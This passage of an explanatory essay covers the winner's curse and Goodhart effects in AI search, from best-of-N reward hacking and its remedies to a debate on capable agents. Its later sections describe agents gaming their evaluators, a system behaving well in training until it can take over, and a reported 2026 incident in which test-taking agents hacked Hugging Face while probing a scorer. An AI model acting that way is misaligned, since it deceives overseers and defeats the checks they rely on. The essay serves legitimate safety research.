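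In another test, they added random noise to the verifier's scores. Accuracy generally fell, and on ScienceQA it fell more for beam search than for their method, which accepts each proposed step with a probability that rises with its score. If it rejects five steps in a row, it picks one of them by a random draw that favours higher scores. It writes several solutions this way, then takes a vote among them. At its best setting, the method averaged 63.1% over the five sets, compared with 60.8% for the best version of beam search, and it stayed among the top methods at nearly all budgets.

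### Exact checkers

Search is much safer when a program can check the result exactly. A proof assistant, for example, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. If a language model has a 1% chance of writing a valid proof at each attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% with 100 attempts and over 99.99% with 1,000. More attempts can only help, because an invalid proof never displaces a valid one. Yu and colleagues note that coverage then equals accuracy, giving theorem proving and code generation as examples. With code, this holds only as far as the tests capture what the program should do.

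Even a small rate of false acceptance changes the result. Suppose a fraction p of the answers are right, and a checker accepts all of these but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p/(p + (1 − p)f)

If p and f are both 1%, accuracy can't rise above 50%. Drawing more answers only makes it more likely that the checker accepts one. On a harder problem, where one answer in 1,000 is right and f is still 1%, the ceiling is 9%. Dalal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Agrawal and others that found such a ceiling for best-of-N with process reward models.

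An exact checker at the end also doesn't protect a search that uses a learned verifier along the way. Yu and colleagues' coverage figures measure this combination, since they count every right answer that survives the search. At 32 solutions, someone with a perfect checker would still have solved more problems by sampling independently than by letting the verifier prune the search.

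## Ways to correct the bias and what each leaves uncorrected

Few searches have an exact checker. Without one, designers can lower the highest estimates, test the chosen option on new data, penalise uncertain options or search less hard. Each remedy depends on some knowledge of the errors or the options, and can fail if that knowledge is wrong.

### Bayesian shrinkage

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the chooser knew before making it. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, which statisticians call the prior. If an estimate U has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ, the average true value of the options that receive this estimate is

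W = m + (U − m) × s²/(s² + σ²)

W is the posterior mean. It is close to the original estimate when that estimate is precise, and close to m when it is very noisy. If s and σ are equal, the fraction is a half, which is why the winner's true value was half its estimate in the earlier example with normal values and errors.

If all the options have the same prior and the same σ, the correction lowers the top estimate but keeps the order. It can change the winner when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labelled 50. For each of the other nine, someone rolled two 20-sided dice and added the difference between them to the true number of coins. Those boxes are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but each of the nine holds 45 coins.

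The difference between two such dice has a standard deviation of 8.2. Suppose the chooser knows from experience that boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The fraction is 25/(25 + 66.5), or 0.27, so the label of 60 shrinks to about 49. The chooser therefore takes the box labelled 50 and gets five more coins than the box with the highest label holds.

The result depends on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the label of 60 shrinks only to 54, and the chooser takes the wrong box. Another commenter objected that it often isn't obvious which prior to use. A long list of estimates can help. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the estimates is s² + σ², where s² is the variance of the true values and σ² is the variance of the errors, so subtracting σ² gives s². Statisticians call this approach hierarchical modelling, and it still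 requires a good figure for σ.

### Why correct posterior means do not disappoint

If the prior and the error model are right, picking the option with the highest corrected value doesn't bring the curse back, even though the corrected values are also estimates.

Let D be all the data the chooser has seen, and let W(i) = E[V(i) | D] be the posterior mean of option i. A selection rule uses D to pick an option c. Once D is fixed, c is one particular option, so

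E[V(c) | D] = W(c)

Averaging both sides over D gives E[V(c)] = E[W(c)], so the expected disappointment, E[W(c) − V(c)], is zero. The proof works for any rule that uses only D, or D and a coin toss. It also shows that picking the option with the highest W gives the highest expected true value achievable with the same data.

The proof fails for ordinary unbiased estimates because they satisfy a different condition, E[U(i) | V] = V(i). This condition holds the true values fixed and averages over the errors, but the choice of c depends on those errors. Posterior means instead hold the chooser's data fixed and average over the unknown true values. The guarantee therefore holds on average over many decisions with true values drawn from the prior, but in any single decision the chosen option can still be worth less than its estimate.

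### Flaws in the prior and the error model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replies that the prior and the variance estimates will also contain mistakes. A search over a wide enough space will find options that look good because of those mistakes.

Suppose true values are normal with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the designer assumes the errors are too. The correction then halves every estimate. But ten of the 10,000 options have errors with a standard deviation of 10, and one of these ten has the highest estimate about 97% of the time. The chosen option's corrected value averages 7.7, but its true value averages only about 0.2. Without the ten flawed options, both would average 2.7. A search over ten options drawn at random would be fairly safe, because it would include a flawed one only 1% of the time.

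This is a strong objection to treating the correction as a guarantee, but a weaker one to using it at all, because many mistakes do little harm. A mistake affects the choice only if it favours some options over others. For example, if all options have the same σ, a wrong prior mean shifts every corrected value by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The size of the mistake in the assumed errors also matters. In the earlier example with five good options and five bad ones, the bad options' errors had a standard deviation of 100, and one of them had the highest raw estimate about 90% of the time. If the designer shrinks the estimates using the correct error sizes and a normal prior with the options' actual mean of −5 and standard deviation of 15, they almost never pick a bad option. If they use the same prior but think the larger errors have a standard deviation of 50, half the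 true value, they pick a bad option about 7% of the time. If they think it is 10, a tenth of the true value, they do so 88% of the time, which is almost as often as with no shrinkage.

### Testing the winner on fresh data

A company that has chosen a project can run a pilot before committing to it. If the pilot's errors average zero and are unrelated to the errors behind the choice, its result is an unbiased estimate of the project's value. The company doesn't need a prior or a model of the original errors, but the pilot must measure real outcomes. A second model trained on fresh data can repeat the first model's mistake, as the refugee example showed.

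Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) point out in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* that sample splitting and its more sophisticated successors correct the reported value of the chosen policy, but don't help anyone find a better one if that policy is ineffective.

Estimates from fresh data also become biased once someone uses them to choose among candidates, because that choice is a second, smaller search. If a team tests ten equally good candidates and reports the best result, that result is too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations of the test's error.

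Such a search can still be worthwhile. Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommended checking the options that look best most carefully. Suppose 1,000 options have true values and errors that are independent standard normals. The option with the highest estimate is worth 2.3 on average. If the chooser measures the top ten again, with errors of the same size, and averages each option's two estimates, the new winner is worth about 2.6 on average. The chooser then needs a third measurement, or shrinkage, to get an unbiased estimate of the winner's value.

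### Choosing a policy that the test can confirm

Bastani and her co-authors propose inference-aware policy optimisation, which means choosing a policy with the later test in mind. It applies when people in the test data received treatments at random with known probabilities. An analyst can then evaluate a new policy by giving more weight to people whose treatment the policy makes more likely. If a policy differs greatly from the random assignment, the test data contain few such people, so the policy's estimated benefit is very uncertain.

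The method looks for policies that balance the expected improvement and the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by the standard error of its estimate. It starts from the random assignment and shifts each person's treatment probabilities towards the treatments that look better. With one treatment and a control group, the shift is proportional to the predicted benefit for that person divided by the variance of its estimate.

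At first, moving the policy further raises the expected improvement without lowering the z-score. Once some person's probability of receiving a treatment reaches zero, raising the expected improvement any further lowers the z-score. The analyst has to decide where to stop between that point and the policy that gives each person the treatment with the highest predicted benefit.

Bastani and colleagues tested the method on data from an experiment with 22 text messages that encouraged about 680,000 pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccination. They trained random forests on 474,667 patients and evaluated policies on the other 203,429. The forests predicted that sending each patient the message with the highest estimated effect would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the held-out patients, the estimated increase was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. Under 5% of those patients had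 received the message this policy would have sent them.

A policy from the new method had a similar estimated increase, significant at the 95% level. It gave about half the patients a fixed message and chose randomly among several messages for the rest. Another policy achieved half the increase with 99% confidence. These confidence levels are somewhat overstated if the researchers picked the two policies after seeing the test results, which the paper warns against.

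The researchers also simulated refugee placement. When the match between person and place made no difference, no policy produced a significant improvement, which is the correct result. When the match made a small difference, the new method found improvements at up to 99% confidence, while simply maximising the prediction found no significant ones.

The method therefore makes a real improvement easier to confirm, but in these tests didn't make the improvement much larger. It also leaves the model's predictions inflated, so the analyst still needs the held-out data.

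### Pessimism in best-of-N

A pessimistic search ranks options by a low plausible value instead of the central estimate. One way to do this is to use the lowest of several critics' estimates, which worked well for simulated robots. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the idea to language models and work out how much it can help.

The reward model's error, ε, is the square root of its average squared error over the base model's ordinary answers. The coverage coefficient, C, measures how well the base model covers the answers of a better policy. It is the average of p*(y)/p(y) over the better policy's answers, where p(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y and p*(y) is the probability that the better policy does. If the base model is right 1% of the time and the better policy gives the same right answers in the same proportions but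 no wrong ones, C is 100. A high C means that the base model rarely gives good answers.

For values between 0 and 1, the regret of best-of-N compared with the better policy is at most a constant times

C ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N

This holds once N is large enough relative to C. As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one.

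The second term arises because Best-of-N can return an answer only if one of the N draws produced it, so it returns any given answer at most N times as often as the base model does. The average squared error of the returned answer is therefore at most Nε², and its average error is at most ε√N. Huang and her co-authors construct cases in which the regret grows at about this rate.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the base model's answers is worthless, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. Half of the remaining answers are worth 0.8 and half are worth 0.2, and the reward model scores them correctly. Its root-mean-square error, ε, is then only 0.01. If we pick the highest-scoring of ten answers, it is worth about 0.8 on average. A sample of 10,000 contains at least one worthless answer 63% of the time, and we then pick a worthless answer, so the average value falls to 0.29. With 100,000 answers,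 the average is close to zero.

The pessimistic method, which the paper calls InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight:

weight = max(0, U − t)/k

The designer sets k, and the algorithm chooses the cut-off t so that the weights average one. In the example, k = 0.1 gives a cut-off of 0.6. Answers that score 0.2 get a weight of zero, those that score 0.8 get a weight of 2, and worthless answers get a weight of 4. The method therefore returns a worthless answer 4 times in 10,000 and almost always returns an answer worth 0.8.

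In practice, the algorithm draws N answers to calculate t, then goes through them and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first one it accepts. Drawing more answers makes the calculation of t more accurate but doesn't make the selection more extreme, whereas in best-of-N, N controls both the amount of computation and the strength of selection.

With the best k, the pessimistic method's regret is at most a constant times ε√C, and no method can guarantee better, apart from the constant. Best-of-N with the best N guarantees only a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. If ε fell by a factor of 1,000, the bound would fall by a factor of 1,000 for the pessimistic method but only 100 for best-of-N. However, best-of-N does nearly as well when the better policy makes no answer much more likely than the base model does.

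The best k depends on ε and C, which the designer rarely knows. Too much pessimism wastes the reward model's information. In the example, k = 1 gives a cut-off of −0.5, so poor answers keep much of their weight and the average value falls to 0.59.

Huang and colleagues compared the pessimistic method with best-of-N at N = 8,192, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The tests covered school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The clearest difference was on school mathematics with the weakest reward model, where best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model and the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. The pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers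 used the best k for each case but did not tune N for best-of-N.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative. It limits how far the whole distribution of answers can move, so it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones. They instead subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score.

The penalty is based on the prediction error of a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. This error tends to be larger on answers unlike those the network saw in training, so unfamiliar answers tend to be penalised more. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used a similar error for the opposite purpose, as a bonus for exploring new situations.

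The researchers trained the network on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on that set and two harder ones. The answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
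| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combined score was more accurate at N = 512 than the reward model alone was at its best N. The paper says that accuracy rose steadily with N, but its figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model.

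Some of the improvement may come from formatting, because the questions asked for the final answer in a set format. The paper shows that on one question, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer that ignored the format from first place to 996th out of 1,000. On another, it moved a short, correct answer that followed the format from 976th to first. A typical answer is also more likely to be correct when the language model usually gets the question right, as it does on GSM8K. The penalty does not protect against a wrong answer that looks typical.

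The penalty's effectiveness also depends on the size of the network that predicts the features and on which features it predicts. A larger network reproduced the reward model's features more closely but gave lower final accuracy, probably because it reproduced them well even for unfamiliar answers. At N = 512 and the same penalty strength, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 74.9% when the network predicted a random network's features instead of the reward model's. Yu and colleagues' proof that their approach beats best-of-N covers only a simplified linear setting.

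### Ensembles and the errors their members share

Designers can also measure uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their scores. They then rank answers by the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between the models. Suppose k reward models each have an error with standard deviation σ on an answer, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

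σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the scores of five models reduces the standard deviation of the error from σ to 0.77σ, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.71σ. Taking the lowest score has a similar limit, because an answer that every model overrates still gets too high a score. Reward models often share errors because they learn from the same comparisons and have similar architectures.

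The measurements fit this account. In the earlier search for robot bodies, averaging several networks' predictions and taking the lowest prediction each improved the best proposal, but neither made it as good as the best body in the training data. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of language models by Eisenstein and others. According to its title, reward-model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". In the refugee example with ridge regression, retrained models agreed closely on a gain that did not exist, so their agreement was not evidence of a real gain.

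### Limits on the amount of search

A simpler remedy is to stop optimising before overrated options dominate the selection, either by capping N in best-of-N or by ending policy training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, stopping training early gave about the same trade-off as a KL penalty.

Gui and colleagues suggest using labelled answers to set the cap at the first N where one more answer no longer raises average true value. This is the best N if average true value has only one peak as N grows. The cap must stay within the range that the labelled data cover, because a small test can miss a fault that affects only the very highest scores.

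*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers so that the designer can set the average amount of selection to any level, not just those available with a whole number N. It also introduces HedgeTune, which looks for the setting at which true value peaks. The paper reports that this tuning clearly outperforms standard best-of-N with little extra computation. Finding the peak requires information about true value, which the reward model's scores alone can't provide.

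*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts selection separately for each prompt, using only the scores. It measures how concentrated the answers' scores are near the maximum of 1. If the share of answers scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ), κ describes the tail. About 1% of answers score above 0.99 when κ = 1, and about 10% do when κ = 2.

The method estimates κ from the top K scores with the standard Hill estimator. For each of these scores, it divides the next-highest score's distance from the maximum possible score, where "next-highest" means the first score below the top K, by the score's own distance from that maximum. It then averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the maximum possible score is 1 and the four highest scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the estimate for K = 3 is the average of ln 4, ln 2 and ln(4/3), or 0.79. A small K makes the estimate noisy, while a large K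 includes answers that don't belong to the tail. The estimate then determines whether selection is more optimistic or more pessimistic.

This takes less work than Gui and colleagues' cap because it needs no labelled answers. But many high scores can mean either many good answers or many overrated ones, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

### Quantilisation

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which limits search without requiring any information about the errors. The designer starts with a distribution p over options that are normally acceptable, such as the plans people usually make. The quantiliser ranks these options by their estimated value U, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and samples from that fraction in proportion to p.

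Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, including one the designer has not thought of. An option in the top fraction has a new probability of p(y)/q, and every other option has a new probability of zero. (If an option falls on the boundary, the quantiliser keeps only part of its probability.) The new probability Q(y) is therefore never more than p(y)/q, and so

Σ Q(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(y)c(y)

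Quantilisation multiplies the expected cost by at most 1/q, however wrong the value model is.

For example, suppose one in 100,000 of a company's usual plans leads to an accident that costs $1 million, so the expected cost is $10 per plan. A quantiliser with q = 1% can raise this to at most $1,000. It reaches that maximum if the value model ranks all the dangerous plans in the top 1%, because the quantiliser then picks one of them once in 1,000 choices on average. If a dangerous plan has the highest estimate, a full search picks it every time.

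Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, because it makes no option more than N times as likely. A quantiliser with q = 1/N makes better use of the same limit, because it makes every option in the top 1/N of the ranking the full N times as likely. If true values and errors are independent standard normal variables, a 1% quantiliser returns options worth 1.9 on average, compared with 1.8 for the best of 100.

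The guarantee is useful only if dangerous plans are rare in the trusted distribution. If 2% of its plans are dangerous, a 1% quantiliser may pick a dangerous one every time. The guarantee is also much weaker when the quantiliser acts repeatedly. Ten successive choices with q = 10% can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so it is safer to quantilise over whole plans. If excellent plans are rare in the trusted distribution, the quantiliser rarely finds one.

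### What each remedy requires and costs

| Remedy | What the designer needs in advance | Value it may forgo |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian shrinkage | The prior and the size of each option's error | None if both are right |
| Fresh data | Real outcomes that played no part in the choice | Whatever those data could have added to training |
| Inference-aware optimisation | Past random assignment with known probabilities | Some expected improvement, in return for a clearer test |
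| Pessimism or an ensemble | A measure of uncertainty that is high wherever the model overrates options | Good options that look uncertain |
| A cap on search | Labelled options that show where true value peaks | Better options that only a larger search would find |
| Quantilisation | A trusted distribution with a low expected cost | Most of the benefit of the very best options |

In the earlier example with 10,000 options, shrinkage followed by a full search returns an option worth 2.7 on average if the designer is right about all the errors. A 1% quantiliser returns 1.9 and the best of 100 returns 1.8, so limiting the search gives up about a third of the available value.

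If ten of the 10,000 options have errors ten times larger than the designer believes, the full search returns only about 0.2. The quantiliser still returns 1.8 and the best of 100 about 1.7. A pessimistic search would return about 2.7 if its measure of uncertainty identified the ten flawed options, but only about 0.2 if it did not. A fresh measurement of the full search's winner would usually expose the problem, because the corrected estimate would be near 7.7 and the new result near zero. The chooser could then reject that option and test the next one, as long as testing does no lasting harm.

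## Whether the argument holds for capable agents that search over plans

An AI agent that tests a plan by carrying it out in the world can do lasting harm. Some AI safety researchers therefore expect the winner's curse to be most dangerous in capable agents that search over their own plans. Others think a capable agent would anticipate the problem and plan differently.

### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky makes the case for danger in *Goodhart’s Curse*, which distinguishes three quantities. V is what humans truly value. T is the formal target that designers give the agent, hoping that it captures V. U is the agent's current estimate of T. The error in U therefore has two parts:

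U − V = (U − T) + (T − V)

U − T comes from the agent's ignorance of its target, and T − V comes from the designers' mistakes in defining it. The argument has four premises:

- T is higher than V for some plans, because designers can't define human values without mistakes.
- The agent picks the plan with the highest U, and U approaches T as the agent learns.
- A more capable agent searches more plans, so it reaches more of the places where T is too high.
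- Plans with a very high T are unusually likely to owe it to the designers' mistakes.

Yudkowsky concludes that a capable agent will tend to choose plans that are much worse for people than their scores suggest. Searching for high scores is enough to cause this, even if the agent isn't hostile.

Learning can close the gap between U and T, because the agent can investigate what T is, but not the gap between T and V, because the agent has no reason to care about V where the two differ. In Yudkowsky's example, the designers define human values as what human brains want, in some particular sense. A young agent knows little about brains, so it treats a person's warning not to kill the cat as evidence about T. Later it scans a brain in full detail and finds that T is highest when it feeds everyone heroin, and it then learns nothing new about T from people shouting "stop".

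Suppose a plan's true value V, the designers' mistake T − V and the agent's own error U − T are independent standard normal variables, and the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate U out of 1,000. The winning estimate averages 5.6, with about 1.9 from each of the three parts. Once the agent knows T exactly, the winning score averages 4.6, with 2.3 from V and 2.3 from the designers' mistakes. The chosen plan is then better on average, and the average disappointment (the estimate minus the true value) falls from 3.7 to 2.3. But the agent also selects more strongly for the designers' mistakes, because its own errors no longer affect the ranking.

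An agent could protect people by avoiding plans when it is unsure of T. Yudkowsky objects that this works only while the agent is unsure about the same plans that the designers got wrong. In the heroin example, the protection ends with the brain scan. Designers could choose a target that the agent can never be certain about, but if no evidence can reduce its uncertainty, human protests can't either. An extremely cautious agent might never act, and its programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that seem safe.

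### When a wrong target does harm

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse, and he gives a counterexample. If the proxy and the goal are positively correlated and jointly normal, picking the option with the highest proxy value is the best strategy and probably gets a very good result. The calculation above is an example of this case.

He also hints at the missing condition. If T counts smiles and V measures happiness, an agent that maximises T might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces. That plan would be worthless by V because it would make nobody happy. The best plan by V would still do fairly well on T, because a world of truly happy people would contain more smiles than usual.

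Later work identifies some of the conditions. As an earlier section described, those found by Thomas and Kwa, and by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, concern the tails of the errors. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, studies a different case, in which the target leaves out some of the things people care about.

Neth starts from a theorem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. Suppose the world has several features, each of which uses limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of these features. Maximising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were any higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

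In Neth's example, true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with x at 4.25 and y at zero. This lowers the value of a world that started at 3 of each from 6 to 4.25, but raises the value of one that started at 2 of each from 4 to 4.25, so pursuing an incomplete target can still be better than doing nothing.

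Neth proposes a condition under which maximising the proxy is guaranteed to eventually make things worse than they are today. Some feature omitted from the proxy must now be above its minimum, and every possible world in which that feature is at its minimum must be worse than the present one. The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens, and the model leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour.

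### Garrabrant's four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, develop a classification that Scott Garrabrant had proposed earlier. It has four kinds of failure:

- **Regressional:** selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. This is the winner's curse in its basic form.
- **Extremal:** the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
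- **Causal:** acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. Someone who builds many windmills in a windy place may slow the wind there.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals takes advantage of the choice of proxy.

They write that the regressional kind "cannot be avoided". This is true of the gap between an inexact proxy and the goal, but a chooser who knows the size of the errors can allow for it using Bayesian shrinkage.

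In Yudkowsky's argument, the agent's estimation errors, U − T, produce mainly regressional failures. The designers' mistakes can produce all four kinds of failure, but his examples are mostly extremal. For example, people's desires may be a fair guide to their good in ordinary life but a terrible one once heroin is an option. If the agent altered people's brains to make them easier to satisfy, the failure would be causal.

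*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier post by Garrabrant, gives a numerical example of an extremal failure. The proxy is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and the true value equals the proxy except at 1,000, where it is zero. The correlation between them is 0.994. A search over ten random options picks the worthless one about 1% of the time, but a search over 1,000 picks it 63% of the time.

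The same post describes an adversarial failure in which the agent works against its designers. The designers select AI systems that behave well in training, when no system has enough power to take over. A system with other goals could behave well until it has that power. Yudkowsky's argument describes a different danger, because its agent has no hidden goal and searches for high scores on the target it was given.

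### Turner's case against maximising a grader

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that designers should avoid building agents that face this problem, rather than try to give them a perfect target. He considers an agent in which an actor proposes plans and a grader, a value model, scores them. The grader might estimate how many diamonds each plan would produce, while the actor's only aim is to find the plan with the highest score.

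If some plan would fool the grader into giving a higher score than any plan that doesn't fool it, the actor succeeds by finding that plan. The designers wanted diamonds, but they built an actor that aims at high estimates of diamonds. Turner points out that the difficulty is the same for simple and complicated goals, so it can't come only from the complexity of human values.

He illustrates this with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares only about doing what his mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he learns what sways his mother's judgement, and eventually he can earn top ratings without working.

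Turner's objection concerns what the finished agent aims at. Developers can still use a grader to reward an agent during training, because the agent may come to care about diamonds, for example, rather than the grader's score. The argument applies even if the actor doesn't tamper with a physical scoring device. The grader could be a prediction of what Albert Einstein would think of a plan, and the actor would then look for plans that would mislead him.

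Turner's personal judgement was that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence. He was about 95% confident of this, and about 90% confident that it would hold even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the actor. He accepts that maximisation can be safe, for example when the grader approves only a short list of plans that the designers already specified. The danger arises when the designers want the agent to find a good plan that they couldn't have specified themselves.

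### An agent that foresees its own errors

Turner's alternative is an agent whose values influence its thinking at every stage, including its choice of what to think about next. An agent that cares about making diamonds could predict that searching every possible plan for the one it would rate highest would turn up a plan it had rated highly by mistake. Such a plan would yield few diamonds, so the agent has a reason not to start the search. It might work on better ways of making diamonds instead.

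Charles Foster, a commenter, explained that a simple maximiser considers what would happen if it carried out a certain plan, while a reflective agent also considers what would happen if it generated plans by a certain method. The reflective agent can then reject a method that tends to produce misleading plans without examining the plans themselves.

*All I know is Goodhart* reaches a compatible conclusion about agents that do maximise something. Such an agent can greatly reduce a certain type of Goodhart effect just by expecting it, though it needs other information to find a good outcome. The proof about posterior means in the previous section is a stronger version of the same point, for an agent with the right prior and model of its errors.

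This protection applies to the agent's own values. In Yudkowsky's terms, foresight can deal with U − T but has no effect on T − V. Turner accepts that an agent with bad values would be deadly, but he doesn't think of values as a target to maximise, so he doesn't expect every small difference to matter. He imagines two diamond fanatics, one preferring pink diamonds and the other white. If both became superintelligent, he argues, both would still make diamonds, while an agent that cared only about ratings of diamonds would not.

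### Does a reflective planner still select?

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked whether such an agent would still be maximising over the plans it did consider. He pointed out that people already plan in the way Turner describes, and they still fall for scams and join cults. Turner replied that he seldom considers more than three plans at a time, so his errors are small. He agreed that an agent could choose a bad plan by mistake, but said it wouldn't be looking for one.

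A planning program that Turner sketched still selects for overestimated plans. It starts from doing nothing and generates five changes to the current plan at a time. It accepts the first change that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and it stops when none of the five does. Suppose all plans are equally good, the agent values doing nothing correctly, and its estimates of all other plans have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The final plan is then overestimated by about 1.5σ on average, roughly the same as if the agent had picked the highest-rated of nine plans. This supports Turner's claim that the curse comes in degrees, but the agent is safe only if σ is small for the plans it generates.

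Other commenters compared human planning to sampling from a model of plausible plans, which they considered very different from maximising a score. One of them replied that the two are closely related, because such sampling resembles maximising a score with a penalty for departing from the usual plans. That penalty is the KL penalty from earlier sections, so it protects the agent only if the errors are light-tailed.

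### Competition and mistaken foresight

Dai also argued that an AI that searched less hard would lose to a rival with the same resources that searched harder. Turner thought this was backwards, because an agent that searches all plans has to spend effort defending itself against its own misleading plans. A third commenter thought developers would have to find a way to get the benefits of planning without the danger, unless planning turned out to be ineffective or they could persuade everyone to avoid it. Turner answered that he wasn't against planning and had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without any risk.

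The robot experiments described earlier suggest that both Dai and Turner could be right, because search made results worse when value estimates were unreliable and helped on difficult tasks when they were better. Competition would therefore favour as much search as an agent's estimates can support. But it would tend to reduce only the errors that harm the agent or its owner. If a company's agent pursues profit through a plan that harms other people, the company may still outcompete its rivals.

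The agent's foresight is also an estimate. A commenter called tailcalled imagined the child who values hard work reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. Turner agreed that this could happen, and called it an upward error in the child's evaluation. He again replied that the child hadn't been trying to fool himself.

Turner also conceded to Dai that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought. Dai added that, to be as capable as a human society, an AI might have to search as much as the whole society does, and among less familiar ideas. It could then come across dangerous ideas at least as often as people do. As with the ten flawed options in the previous section, caution would protect the agent only if it recognised which ideas were dangerous.

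Another objection was that giving an agent good values runs into the same problem as building a good grader. Developers instil values by rewarding good behaviour in training, so if a plan fools them, they reward the wrong values. A defender of Turner's view replied that developers might learn to read the reasons behind an agent's decisions, and reward good reasons even when the plan is too complicated to judge. That would help, but it requires a reliable way to read an agent's reasoning.

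### Errors found by chance and errors found on purpose

Best-of-N selects answers without using any knowledge of why the reward model scored them highly. An agent that understands its evaluator can start from a known weakness and devise a plan that exploits it.

If an evaluator's errors are rare, that protects people from a blind search but not from an agent that has worked out the evaluator's weakness. Suppose the evaluator badly overestimates one plan in a trillion. A blind search through a million random plans has about a one in a million chance of including such a plan, while the agent might write one at the first attempt.

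Some agents already study their evaluators. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they inferred that the agents wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked. The incident doesn't show whether the agents valued a high score for its own sake, as Turner's actor does.

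Some results about random error still apply to an agent of this kind. It can't find an error larger than the largest one in its search space, so the bound σ√(2 ln n) holds if the errors are light-tailed and n counts every plan the agent could construct. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, and the bound is 43σ, compared with 5.3σ for a million plans. The largest error would be smaller if similar plans had similar errors. The calculation also assumes that errors stay light-tailed far beyond the range a tester could observe.

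Limits on how far an agent's choices can depart from a trusted distribution also still work when the agent is capable. The quantiliser's guarantee, for example, holds no matter how accurately the plan-ranking system models its evaluator. But the designers must choose the trusted distribution, and the agent must not be able to influence it.

Tests on random plans become much less informative, because they measure how often the evaluator makes mistakes but not how easily an agent could construct a plan that it misjudges. The earlier result that independent errors can't make a search worse than random choice also gives little reassurance. When a plan is designed to exploit a weakness in the evaluator, the contents that cause the large error may also make the plan harmful.

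Even a fresh test of the winning plan is less reliable when a capable agent chose the plan than when best-of-N did. An agent that expects a pilot study could choose a plan that does well in the pilot and badly afterwards, whereas best-of-N selection can't be tailored to a later test that played no part in the scores.

### Mathematics and assumptions about future agents

Statistics supports the claim that U approaches T, as long as the agent keeps receiving informative evidence about T. The mathematics of maxima supports the claim that a larger search reaches larger errors, if the errors vary across the plans it adds. But the argument also assumes that a more capable agent will search more plans in the relevant sense. Such an agent could instead generate a few good plans and estimate their value accurately. Better estimates would reduce U − T, but the designers' mistakes would remain.

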